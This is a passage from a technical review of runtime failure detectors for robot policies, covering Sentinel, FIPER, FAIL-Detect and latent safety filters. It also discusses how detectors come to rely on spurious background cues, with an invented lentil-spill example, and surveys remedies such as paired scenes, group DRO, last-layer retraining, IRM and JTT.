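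STAC misses failures in which the policy confidently does the wrong thing, because the policy's plans stay consistent. In scenes chosen to produce mostly this kind of failure, it caught only 44%. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. Stopping the robot when either component raises an alarm increased the share of failures caught to 93%. Agia and colleagues report that, on a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. With only 10 failures, the true share caught could be as low as about 69%.

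*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, FIPER, that combines signals in the opposite way. It raises an alarm only when two scores exceed their thresholds at the same time.

The first score measures how novel the observation is. A small network with fixed random weights turns the policy's image features into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers for successful attempts. The score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is larger for unfamiliar features. The other score measures the policy's uncertainty. FIPER samples many plans from the policy and computes their entropy, which is high when the plans scatter in all directions. Entropy is low when the plans form two tight groups, even if the groups are far apart, as when the policy could pass an obstacle on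 the left or the right.

FIPER needs only successful attempts for training and calibration, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The next table shows results averaged over five tasks, each with deliberately altered objects or starting positions.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Separate quantile for each time step | 91% | 65% |
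| Both scores high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| Either score high | Separate quantile for each time step | 100% | 5% |
| Either score high | One conformal threshold | 93% | 43% |

Requiring both scores greatly reduces the false alarms from harmless novelty, but the version that caught 91% of failures still flagged 35% of successes. It also uses the only type of threshold that the paper's formal limit on false alarms doesn't cover. If one attempt in 20 fails and these rates hold, the robot would have about seven false alarms for every real one. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a familiar kitchen, because the test scenes were altered.

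Sentinel can stop on either component's alarm because each one rarely flags a success. FIPER's novelty score flags too many successes to be used alone, so FIPER raises an alarm only when a second signal agrees. That requirement could make it miss the elbow knocking the glass over. The image is novel, but the policy may continue its lift with no sign of uncertainty, and FIPER would then raise no alarm.

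On a real robot, harmless changes can also make a calibrated threshold unusable. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns a novelty score from successful attempts and sets a threshold that varies during the task. The best-performing score uses a generative model trained to convert observations from successful attempts into standard Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector, which is usually longer for unfamiliar observations.

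Picking the best of the nine tested scores for each task gave a reported average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy an engineer could expect, because the engineer would have to choose a score before knowing which one would work best.

In simulation, the researchers moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through each attempt, and thresholds calibrated in the original scene still worked. On the real robot, one test used a green towel instead of a white or grey one to wipe up a spill. Another began with a crumpled towel to fold and a blue spatula beside it. In these tests, most of the methods did worse with thresholds from the original scenes, and some flagged nearly every successful attempt.

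Xu and colleagues got better results by recalibrating with successful attempts from each new scene. For the lentil robot, someone would have to supervise a series of successful lifts at the marble counter before relying on the alarm there. They also argue that some of the flagged successes deserved an alarm because the robot was slow or jerky. This is reasonable, but an operator who only wants to know whether the lentils will spill would still count them as false alarms.

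UNISafe has the same difficulty in principle. In a second car test, where the car had to avoid a circle in the middle of an arena, leaving the arena was unfamiliar but safe. To stop the filter from penalising this, the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the novelty penalty outside the arena. A robot with only a camera would lack the true position needed to do this. The Jenga filter tolerated a block of a new colour because the disagreement score stayed below the threshold, but larger visual changes made it halt. Seo and colleagues explicitly assume that there are no visual distractions.

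### Combining known failures with anomalies

A single novelty alarm doesn't distinguish a spill from a new tablecloth, though an operator would respond differently to each. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, for a four-legged robot that reads gauges in an office and an industrial site. They trained one world model on 14 videos of successful readings and another on 14 videos of known failures, such as a gauge hidden behind a pipe. Each model predicts the next moment of the video, and a large prediction error means the video is unlike the model's training data.

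The system classifies a video as a success if only the success model has a low error, as a known failure if only the failure model does, and as an anomaly if both errors are above their thresholds. The robot can return later to a gauge it failed to read, or zoom in on one that produced an anomaly.

The next table gives the number of test videos that the system classified correctly, for thresholds at two percentiles of the calibration errors.

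| Type of video | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 41 of 45 | 34 of 45 |
| Known failure | 34 of 37 | 33 of 37 |
| Anomaly | 48 of 53 | 41 of 53 |

Higher thresholds made every result worse. More anomalies fell below at least one threshold, and more successes fell below both and so fit no category. The 90th percentile gives about 91% accuracy on all three types, but Ho and colleagues chose that threshold and the type of prediction error after comparing several options on the same test videos, so accuracy would probably be lower on new videos.

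The anomalies were also easier to detect than a new hazard would be. They were glare, shadows and blur, which stop the robot from reading the gauge at all and which the paper describes as not unsafe. In the lentil kitchen, such a system might well flag the falling glass as an anomaly, but it might also flag a clean lift on the marble counter, so the operator would still have to look at both.

### Hazards that look familiar

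Suppose the robot puts a closed bag of lentils on a lit hob. The danger comes from the combination of the two. A novelty detector that responds to unfamiliar objects or textures could miss it, because the recordings may contain many closed bags and many lit hobs.

Detectors that use force readings instead of images have a similar limit. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, trained autoencoders on the forces and movements of three industrial robots during normal work. The autoencoders detected failures in plugging in cables and driving screws, such as a misaligned part or a blocked hole, with an AUROC above 0.96. In polishing, they reliably detected only severe failures. The staged polishing faults included sandpaper of the wrong grit and a part displaced by less than 3 cm. A fault that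 barely changes the forces gives the autoencoder little to detect, even if it ruins the part. The colour of the table can't affect a force reading, but force readings wouldn't help with the lentils once they were rolling across the counter.

UNISafe can also miss a hazard when all its networks make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained a world model on 1,500 ordinary drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed low everywhere, and the car crashed. All the networks had learned from drives at normal speed, so they agreed on a wrong prediction.

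Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly. At each step it compares the latent state that the world model predicted, ẑ, with the state z that the encoder infers from the new camera image. The distance between them is the prediction error. The filter uses recent errors to choose a radius q, and then evaluates the next action by the worst safety value within that radius of the predicted state:

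V̄(ẑ) = lowest V(z) among all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

The filter behaves much like the original when predictions are accurate, because q is small, and it intervenes earlier as errors grow and q increases.

The radius is a quantile of the recent errors, and the filter adjusts the level of that quantile as it runs:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here α is the share of errors allowed to exceed the radius, λ is the size of the adjustment, and missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The filter uses the quantile at level 1 − αₜ, so a lower αₜ means a larger radius. With α at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, one miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, and nine steps without a miss raise it back. A fixed cap, calibrated on earlier drives, limits the radius. The filter starts at the cap because it has not yet observed any errors.

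The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter turned the car away from the obstacle in time. Cao and Bansal also report significantly fewer failures than earlier latent safety filters in tests that included robot hardware.

For the lentil robot, this would help with a bag made of slicker plastic that looks like all the others. The bag would slip slightly, the error would rise, and the filter would become cautious before the bag fell. It would help less if the first unexpected event were the accident itself, as when the glass tips over. The method also leaves the safety value V unchanged. If no training label marked a broken glass as a failure, states with a broken glass may have a high safety value, and searching a wider area around the prediction won't necessarily find a low one.

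### Novelty detectors can inherit spurious cues

Many novelty detectors for images use a classifier's output or internal features, so they can miss the same hazards as the classifier. A common rule is to flag an input as novel if the classifier's confidence is low. In the earlier single-frame example, the best classifier gave a pale table with no visible spill a hazard probability of 0.006. A frame with a broken glass on the pale table also shows no spilled lentils, so it might get the same score. The classifier would then be 99.4% confident that the frame was safe, and the novelty detector would not flag the broken glass.

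In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2022) tested how the strength of the spurious correlation affects such detectors. They trained image classifiers on data including Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, and varied how closely the background matched the label. They then tested novelty detection on images such as a water scene with no bird. Detection became much worse as the correlation in the training data became stronger, because a familiar background was enough to make an image look like a known class even when it contained no familiar object.

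*Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) provides supporting evidence. They trained classifiers whose features carried as little background information as possible, and novelty detectors built on these classifiers were substantially better at detecting new objects against familiar backgrounds. Both papers studied image classifiers, and none of the robot experiments in this section varied a spurious correlation in training, so the size of the effect in robots is unknown.

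Training without failure labels removes one source of the problem, since the table has no hazard label to correlate with. But a novelty score can still depend on whatever is easiest to model. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes responded more to simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than to the camera images. Such a score would respond when the gripper lost the bag of lentils, but it could easily miss the elbow knocking over a glass while the gripper held the bag firmly.

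## How can reliance on the background be found before deployment?

Engineers can find reliance on the background by changing only the background or only the hazard and checking how the detector's output changes. As the first lentil example showed, a detector can rely on the background and still score well on an ordinary test.

The next table is invented. It gives a lentil detector's results on new recordings with the same mix of tables as the first example.

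| | Spills | Flagged | Recall | Safe lifts | Flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark table | 180 | 178 | 99% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Pale table | 20 | 8 | 40% | 760 | 15 | 2% |
| Total | 200 | 186 | 93% | 800 | 27 | 3% |

An engineer who saw only the bottom row would probably approve this detector. Its worst-group recall is 40%.

### From separate recall to paired scenes

The easiest test is to report recall separately for each background, as in the table. It needs no new recordings, only a note of which table each attempt used. Here, 12 of the 14 missed spills happened at the pale table, but this breakdown doesn't show why. Those spills may have been smaller, or lentils may be harder to see on a pale surface. The 40% is also a rough estimate because it is based on only 20 spills.

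A stronger test is to show the detector the same hazard on a different background. The engineers repeat the 20 pale-table spills at the dark table, with the same motion and the same amount of lentils. If the detector now flags 19 of them, the difference comes from the table. Spilled lentils could still just be harder to see on the pale table, so the engineers should also move safe lifts to the dark table. If that raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 30%, hidden lentils can't be the reason, because none were spilled. Editing the images is quicker than repeating the motion, but it can damage them, which is why the ImageNet-9 experiments also pasted objects onto other backgrounds from the object's own class.

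In the third test, the engineers remove the hazard, here the loose lentils, from each spill scene and photograph it again with everything else in place. If the detector still flags, say, 54 of the 180 dark-table scenes and none of the 20 pale ones, something other than the loose lentils is setting off those alarms. This test can reveal reliance on a cue that nobody had thought of, such as the roll of paper towels, because the cue is still in the picture. However, it doesn't identify the cue, which may be legitimate evidence, like the bag lying on its side.

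Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues applied a version of this test to images of skin lesions, some of them cancerous, in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019). They covered each lesion with a black box that usually hid about 70% of the image, then trained and tested networks on what remained. The networks still did much better than chance, and better than the AUROC of 0.67 that 157 dermatologists had achieved on a different set of uncovered images. Networks given entirely black images scored 0.5, which is chance level.

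Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the datasets contain cues from the way people took the pictures. That is likely, but their boxes were larger for the largest lesions, so the covered images may still have contained some information about size. Since they trained new networks on the covered images, the result shows which cues the images contain but not whether a network trained on whole images would use them. To test an existing detector, engineers have to give it the altered images without retraining it.

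A detector can pass the third test and still rely on the background. If it needs both loose lentils and a dark table, it raises no alarm once the lentils are gone, but it misses every spill at the pale table. Pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard can reveal this, because the detector has to flag one scene and not the other. In the invented case, it does so for at most 126 of the 180 pairs at the dark table and 8 of the 20 at the pale one, or 67% overall. The false alarm rate of 3% hid this problem because nearly all the safe lifts in the recordings were at the pale table.

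The next table shows the result each test would give for four idealised detectors. Each cell lists the result for the dark table first and the pale table second.

| What triggers the alarm | Recall | Alarms after removing the lentils | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose lentils | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| A dark table | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Loose lentils or a dark table | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
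| Loose lentils on a dark table | 100%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

Only the last column has a different result for every detector. Recall alone can't distinguish the first detector from the third, and removing the lentils can't distinguish the first from the fourth. The pairs have to cover both tables, because the fourth detector would get a perfect score at the dark table alone.

### Making the pairs

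Setting up paired scenes on a real robot takes effort. Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024), in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, propose making small, specific changes to existing test cases instead of collecting many independent ones. They compared the effort with the information gained, both in a simulated manipulation task and on a physical robot that followed navigation instructions. They recommend contrast sets as more informative than a small ordinary test. Their sets evaluate policies, but contrast sets save effort in the same way when testing a hazard detector.

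Image editing is another way to get pairs. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) started from images that broke a written content policy, for example by showing a weapon, and had a model edit out the offending part. They made 1,510 pairs and asked vision-language models to judge each image against the policy. The most common error by far was to call both images safe. GPT-4o, now an old model, had a recall of 39% on the pairs and 46% on the dataset that the unsafe images came from.

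Edited pairs need checking. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits and people rejected 23% of the rest, leaving only about one in five usable. The edited image was also always the safe one, so a detector could in principle tell safe images from unsafe ones by traces of editing. *FailBench* describes the same problem in robot data, where many benchmarks create failures by altering successful recordings, and a detector can score well by recognising the alterations. Editing the unsafe image too, without changing the hazard, would help control for this.

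Helbling and colleagues also found that one model made more errors when its image encoder gave the two images in a pair similar features, so a failure on a pair may come from the encoder rather than the final classifier.

### Does the internal state keep the hazard?

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* uses paired scenes to test the encoder directly. In a simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The ball's position and speed come from motion sensors, but a block at a random place in the maze appears only in the camera images. A filter checks each planned action and brakes if it classifies the action as unsafe. The two scenes in each of the 600 pairs differ only in the block's position, so the same action causes a collision in one scene and not in the other.

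The paper compares filters that read three different internal states. The first is the planner's own state, from a world model trained without safety labels. The second comes from the same kind of world model, but one also trained to predict those labels. The third comes from a separate encoder trained only for safety. Each filter uses the same kind of small classifier, with a threshold calibrated to accept about 2% of hazards.

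| Internal state | Pairs separated | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's state | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 96–97% |
| Jointly trained state | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 94–96% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 44–46% |

The planner's state had lost the information about the block. In that state, the two scenes of a typical pair were about 100,000 times closer together than hazard scenes from different pairs, and the filter classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs. It still met its target of missing 2% of all hazards, evidently because most hazards didn't depend on the block. As in the lentil table, the good overall figure hid poor performance on one group, the collisions that only the block could cause, of which the filter missed about 15%.

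The last column, the overlap, measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse when it relies on a given internal state. The paper sorts recorded actions into cells, each holding similar internal states and similar actions. If a cell contains 50 safe actions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell can block the hazard only by refusing the 50 safe actions too. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that fall in such mixed cells. It is also the smallest share that this kind of filter must refuse to block every recorded hazard, because it must refuse every mixed cell but can accept every cell that contains only safe actions.

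The overlap is useful for comparing internal states, but it doesn't predict refusal rates. It depends on how finely the cells divide the data. Raising the number of groups of internal states from 100 to 200 lowered the safety encoder's overlap to 37%, though the encoder kept its lead. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, which is how the filter on the planner's state refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%.

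These differences affected the planner's performance. It reached 72% of reachable goals both with the safety encoder's filter and with no filter, but the filter cut the share of episodes that ended in a collision with the block from 11% to 1%. With the other two filters, the planner reached 39% and 32% of reachable goals. The safety encoder's filter did let more episodes end at a wall, 6% against 1% or fewer.

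The study used one maze and one world model, and its safety encoder also had a different architecture and a much smaller output than the other two encoders, so the results don't establish that every robot needs a separate safety encoder. The pairs test whether a state keeps the core feature, but they don't vary the maze's colours or lighting, so a filter could separate all 600 pairs and still depend on the background.

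### Heat maps and the cue nobody suspected

Testing with heat maps, like those that pointed to the copyright tag on the horse pictures, seems easier because it needs no new scenes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested such maps on classifiers known to rely on a spurious feature. They trained the classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees or photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to one class of images.

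To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, researchers added the cue to images that lacked it and that the classifier had assigned to other classes, then counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a classifier spurious if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did. This "spurious score" is a good test on its own, but it only works for a cue that someone already suspects. In the lentil kitchen, engineers who suspected the table could lay a dark cloth under safe lifts and count the new alarms.

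The explanation methods also depended on the user already suspecting the cue. Heat maps could mark the tag or the stripe if the inspected image contained it, but they struggled with the blur. They also tended to mark the tag for normal classifiers that ignored it, which would lead an engineer to look for a fault that doesn't exist. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, so it could detect reliance on the tag and the stripe only if the user thought to name them. Ranking training images by their influence on a prediction worked only when the user chose an image with the cue.

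Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For spurious classifiers, the median answer was 4 without an explanation. Among participants who hadn't been warned about a possible cue, it was 3 with each of the explanation methods. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among those who had been warned, only concept activation lowered the median to 2.

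Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people notice. They trained a program to tell from an explanation whether the classifier relied on a spurious cue. On simple synthetic images, and with classifiers it hadn't been trained on, the program was right about 72–83% of the time from heat maps and 80–89% from influential training images. This fits the earlier case of the blue image borders, where a program found the cue by grouping heat maps after people had missed it. But the EDS program learned from 70 classifiers that relied on the cue it was detecting, and an engineer who doesn't suspect a cue has no such collection.

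Even an accurate heat map may not show what a detector is using. In the human experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), heat maps didn't help people understand a model's failures in one of the scenarios tested. The proposed reason is that the maps show which part of an image a model uses, but not what it uses there. If the map highlights the counter around the bag, the detector may be using the lentils or the surface under them.

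Newer methods inspect a network's internal features and how they connect. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) claims to find spurious features automatically, without human annotation, and gives examples for two ImageNet classes, freight cars and hummingbirds. Two examples don't show how many cues the method would miss.

### Naming a policy's internal features

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, the most careful attempt to inspect the features a robot policy uses. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each vector of the policy's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from the thousands it has learned.

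MIND names features by a fixed rule, whereas in earlier work a person named each feature by looking at the moments when it was most active. The researchers first list concepts such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the feature is active for at least 5% of the moments when the concept is true. The name counts only if it meets the same limits on held-out episodes, spread over at least five of them. For OpenVLA, names held even on a task that no part of the method had used, while individual neurons got no names under the same rule.

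Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the named features affect the policy's actions by forcing one to stay active while the simulated robot moved. With OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. With π0.5, it moved along the right axis but in the opposite direction, so a name that is accurate on new episodes can still poorly describe the feature's effect.

In simulation, a failure monitor that uses only the named features did as well as one that uses all the activations. For π0.5, the named-feature monitor had an AUROC of 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 0.988 and 6% for the other. MIND's basic monitor computes its score as a weighted sum, so an engineer can see how much each concept contributed to an alarm.

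The results on a physical robot were much weaker. Each fit had at most 11 training failures in the pot-and-lid task and at most 14 in the cup-stacking task. The main monitor's AUROC was 0.70 on the first task and 0.60 on the second, and both 95% intervals included chance. The best alternative monitors scored 0.84 and 0.70. The researchers had fixed the designs of these monitors beforehand but picked out the best ones after seeing the results. MIND's written explanation matched the actual failure in 3 of the 8 pot-and-lid failures that the researchers could check.

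Ahmed and colleagues blame short recordings more than the number of failures. The operator stopped the robot about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9–14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with 64–66% for OpenVLA in simulation. When they cut the OpenVLA data to as many attempts as the robot had, the median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. That supports their explanation, but the test kept the features and names learned from the full data, so it doesn't rule out a shortage of attempts as a cause. All 14 cup failures came from one arrangement of the objects, so even a high score there could have meant that the monitor was detecting the arrangement rather than the failure.

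MIND wasn't designed to find spurious features, and its published concepts describe the robot's movements, the objects and the stage of the task. Engineers could add "dark table" to the list and see whether it contributes to alarms, but as with concept activation, they would have to think of it first. Leaving unnamed features out of the monitor protects only partly, because a feature named "bowl grasped" may also respond to the table if the two appeared together in every recording.

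### Features that never vary

Suppose every training and test recording was made under the same yellowish ceiling lamp, and one detector responds to loose lentils while another responds to them only under yellowish light. The second detector would miss every spill in a kitchen with white light. But the two give identical outputs on every test image, including the swapped tables, the cleared scenes and the pairs, so no score computed from those outputs can distinguish them.

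Naming features doesn't help here either. A concept that is true in every frame, such as "yellowish light", is true whenever any feature is active, so under MIND's rule it would pass the 90% limit for every feature. The wooden tabletop was a constant of this kind in the Skittles recordings, and only the later trial with a black cloth could show whether the filter depended on it.

*FailBench* points out that most robot failure benchmarks come from a single collection effort, which holds the robot, camera position, scene and labelling procedure constant. Its data come from fourteen sources, and the best model it tested had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. But the sources differ in several ways at once, so the engineers would have to change only the lamp to find out whether a detector depends on it.

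## What reduces reliance on the background?

The most direct remedy is to record hazards and safe states in the same scenes, so that the background no longer predicts the label. When that is impractical, engineers can edit the recordings, change how the detector learns from them, or limit which parts of the image it uses. The best-known results come from image classifiers and robot policies, so hazard detectors may not improve by the same amount.

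### Balancing the recordings

Suppose the lentil engineers stage 100 spills and 400 safe lifts at each table. A detector that used only the table's colour would then have an AUROC of 0.5. If the engineers stage both outcomes in every session, they also break the link between the label and anything that stays the same for a whole session, such as the afternoon light or the roll of paper towels. This works even for cues they haven't noticed. But cues from the staging itself, such as an operator's hand reaching for the bag, would remain.

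Balancing existing recordings by discarding some of them loses a lot of data. There were only 40 safe lifts at the dark table and 20 spills at the pale one, so keeping equal numbers of both outcomes at each table would leave 120 of the original 1,000 attempts. Removing fewer recordings may be enough, as in the Bookshelf experiment, where removing misleading demonstrations improved a real robot's policy.

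Which examples remain also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared ways of choosing a subset of Waterbirds to train on. A classifier trained on a random subset had a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. A random subset with more of the rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land, raised this to 63.7%. With the same proportions, choosing the easiest examples gave 64.0%, but choosing the hardest gave 52.2%, which erased the gain. A few clear spills at the pale table may therefore help more than the same number of half-hidden ones.

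### Generating new backgrounds

Image editing can put a recorded hazard in scenes that the robot never visited. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the usual steps for photographs. One model finds the object, another traces its outline, and an image generator fills in four different backgrounds. Each new image keeps the original label. This works for a bird, but a spill is harder to outline. If the outline misses spilled lentils, the generator will paint over them, and the detector will learn from an image of a clean counter labelled "spill".

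Tong and colleagues extended the idea to robot videos. Their system edits the first frame from the main camera, for example by changing the table or the time of day. A video generator then produces matching footage for every camera, following the outlines in the original so that the robot's movements stay the same. After training on real and generated videos, the π0 policy's success rate at picking up a toy against new backgrounds rose from 5% to 85% (20 trials). Its success rate in familiar scenes also rose, from 40% to 70%, so reduced reliance on the background is probably not the only reason for the improvement.

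More generated video was not always better. In a separate test, Tong and colleagues measured how far a policy's predicted actions were from the recorded ones:

| Generated videos per real video | Error in new scenes | Error in familiar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0700 | 0.0021 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 |
| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 |

They interpret the jump in error at three as a sign that the mixture becomes incoherent. The error falls again at four, so the jump could also be an accident of training. They also warn that flaws in generated video can introduce new spurious correlations. Engineers should therefore edit safe lifts as well as spills, as with edited test pairs.

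Training on varied images also doesn't force a network to ignore what varies. Kim and colleagues propose DILL, which trains an encoder to give the same output for a video clip when only its appearance changes. The policy then learns to predict that encoder's output for the next moments of the task. On LIBERO-Plus, DILL averaged 69.1% success under visual changes, compared with 38.2% for a similar policy trained on the same altered videos without this encoder. When only the background changed, the figures were 70.0% and 50.5%. OpenVLA-OFT did better on backgrounds, with 93.6%, so DILL's lead over other published policies came from camera changes and image noise.

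The altered videos in DILL cover only the kinds of change its designers chose. Kim and colleagues also point out that a background can be spurious in one setting and relevant in another, so too much invariance can remove useful information. For example, a detector trained to ignore every tabletop would also ignore whether a tabletop is slippery.

These results are for policies. The closest evidence for failure detectors comes from SAFECAST, where training and calibrating on contrast sets improved most of the probes.

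### Giving the worst group more weight

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, leaves the recordings unchanged but replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. With one group for each combination of label and background, Sagawa and colleagues choose the network's parameters θ to minimise

max over g of [(1/n_g) × (sum of loss(θ; x, y) over the examples in group g)]

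where n_g is the number of examples in group g, x is an image and y is its label. In the lentil kitchen, the 20 spills at the pale table make up 2% of the ordinary average. In group DRO they determine the whole objective whenever their average loss is the highest.

The training program keeps a weight for each group. After each example, it raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. Every training example must have a group label, but the finished classifier uses only the image.

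Group DRO does little if the network can memorise the training data, because every group's training loss, including the worst group's, is then close to zero. With standard settings, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorisation and raised this to 84.6%. The penalty did not help by itself, as it reduced worst-group accuracy under ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%.

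Small groups are still easier to memorise than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training then has to reduce the small group's loss further, and worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%.

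The next table compares the methods after a wider search for good settings. "Equal groups" is a much simpler remedy that samples each group equally often.

| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Hair colour, worst group | Hair colour, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Equal groups | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

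Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on both image datasets, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training on a text task, where group DRO helped. In a hazard detector, the lower average accuracy could mean more false alarms in the scenes where the robot spends most of its time.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have features that describe the hazard. *HSFM* (2026) attributes many failures to the decision rule applied to the features, not to missing information. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, changes only that rule. Engineers train a network as usual, freeze everything except its final layer, and fit a new final layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

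Results from *SAGE* (2026) suggest that last-layer retraining, an older method, is still competitive. It had a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.9% for group DRO. It needs group labels only for a held-out set, not for all the training data.

It would also suit two of the hazard detectors described earlier, the *SAFE* probe and the classifier ℓ in a latent safety filter, because both are already small networks on top of existing features. To correct ℓ, engineers would refit it on balanced recordings and then recompute the value function V. But refitting can't restore information that the features have lost, which is why the maze filter needed a separate safety encoder.

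*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) notes that last-layer retraining fails if the balanced set has no examples of the rare combinations, as when every recorded spill happened at the dark table. Its method first trains the features to stay the same when the background changes, then trains the bird classifier. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when every training bird had the matching background. The method doesn't need examples of the rare combinations, but someone still has to know that the background is the problem.

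### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only a record of which environment each example came from. It tries to learn features for which the same linear classifier is best in every environment. In the earlier single-frame example, a dark table multiplied the odds of a hazard by 19. Suppose that in a second kitchen a dark table appears in 70% of hazard frames and 30% of safe ones, which multiplies the odds by only 2.3. No single weight for the table is then best in both kitchens. If a visible spill multiplies the odds by 9 in both kitchens, IRM can keep the spill and drop the table without anyone labelling either. But if the table predicted hazards equally well in both kitchens, IRM's criterion would not exclude it.

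Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) tested whether such methods beat ordinary training when all of them are tuned with equal care. They compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs and sketches or different camera-trap sites. They trained 45,900 networks, each on all but one of a dataset's domains, and tested each network on the domain left out. They tried 20 random settings for each method and used data from the training domains to choose which setting to keep.

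Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%, while the best alternative to ordinary training averaged 67.2%. On the camera-trap photographs, ordinary training scored 47.2%, IRM 47.9% and group DRO 47.0%. This doesn't contradict the Waterbirds results, because group DRO grouped examples only by domain here, rather than by label and background together.

The choice of settings matters a lot on a dataset of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain to another. IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when the settings were chosen using data from the training domains. The scores rose to 70.2% and 58.5% when the settings were chosen using data from the test domain. IRM could therefore produce a better classifier, but engineers would have needed examples from the new scene to identify it.

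Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show modest progress at best. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM scored 81.1% on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, while ordinary training scored 83.8% and a newer method 86.4%. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports gains over ordinary training on several datasets, but its settings were chosen using data from the test domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a study in which more carefully tuned ordinary training beat all the recent methods.

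The advantage of a new method can also depend on how much of the network is trained. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), the proposed method led by about 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks when the encoder was frozen. When the whole network was trained and photographs were the unseen domain, the method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.2% for IRM and 95.1% for ordinary training.

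### When nobody has named the cue

Group DRO and last-layer retraining need someone to have identified the table as a possible cue. One method, JTT ("just train twice"), gets around this by using a biased detector's mistakes in place of group labels. Engineers train one network, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second network with more weight on those examples.

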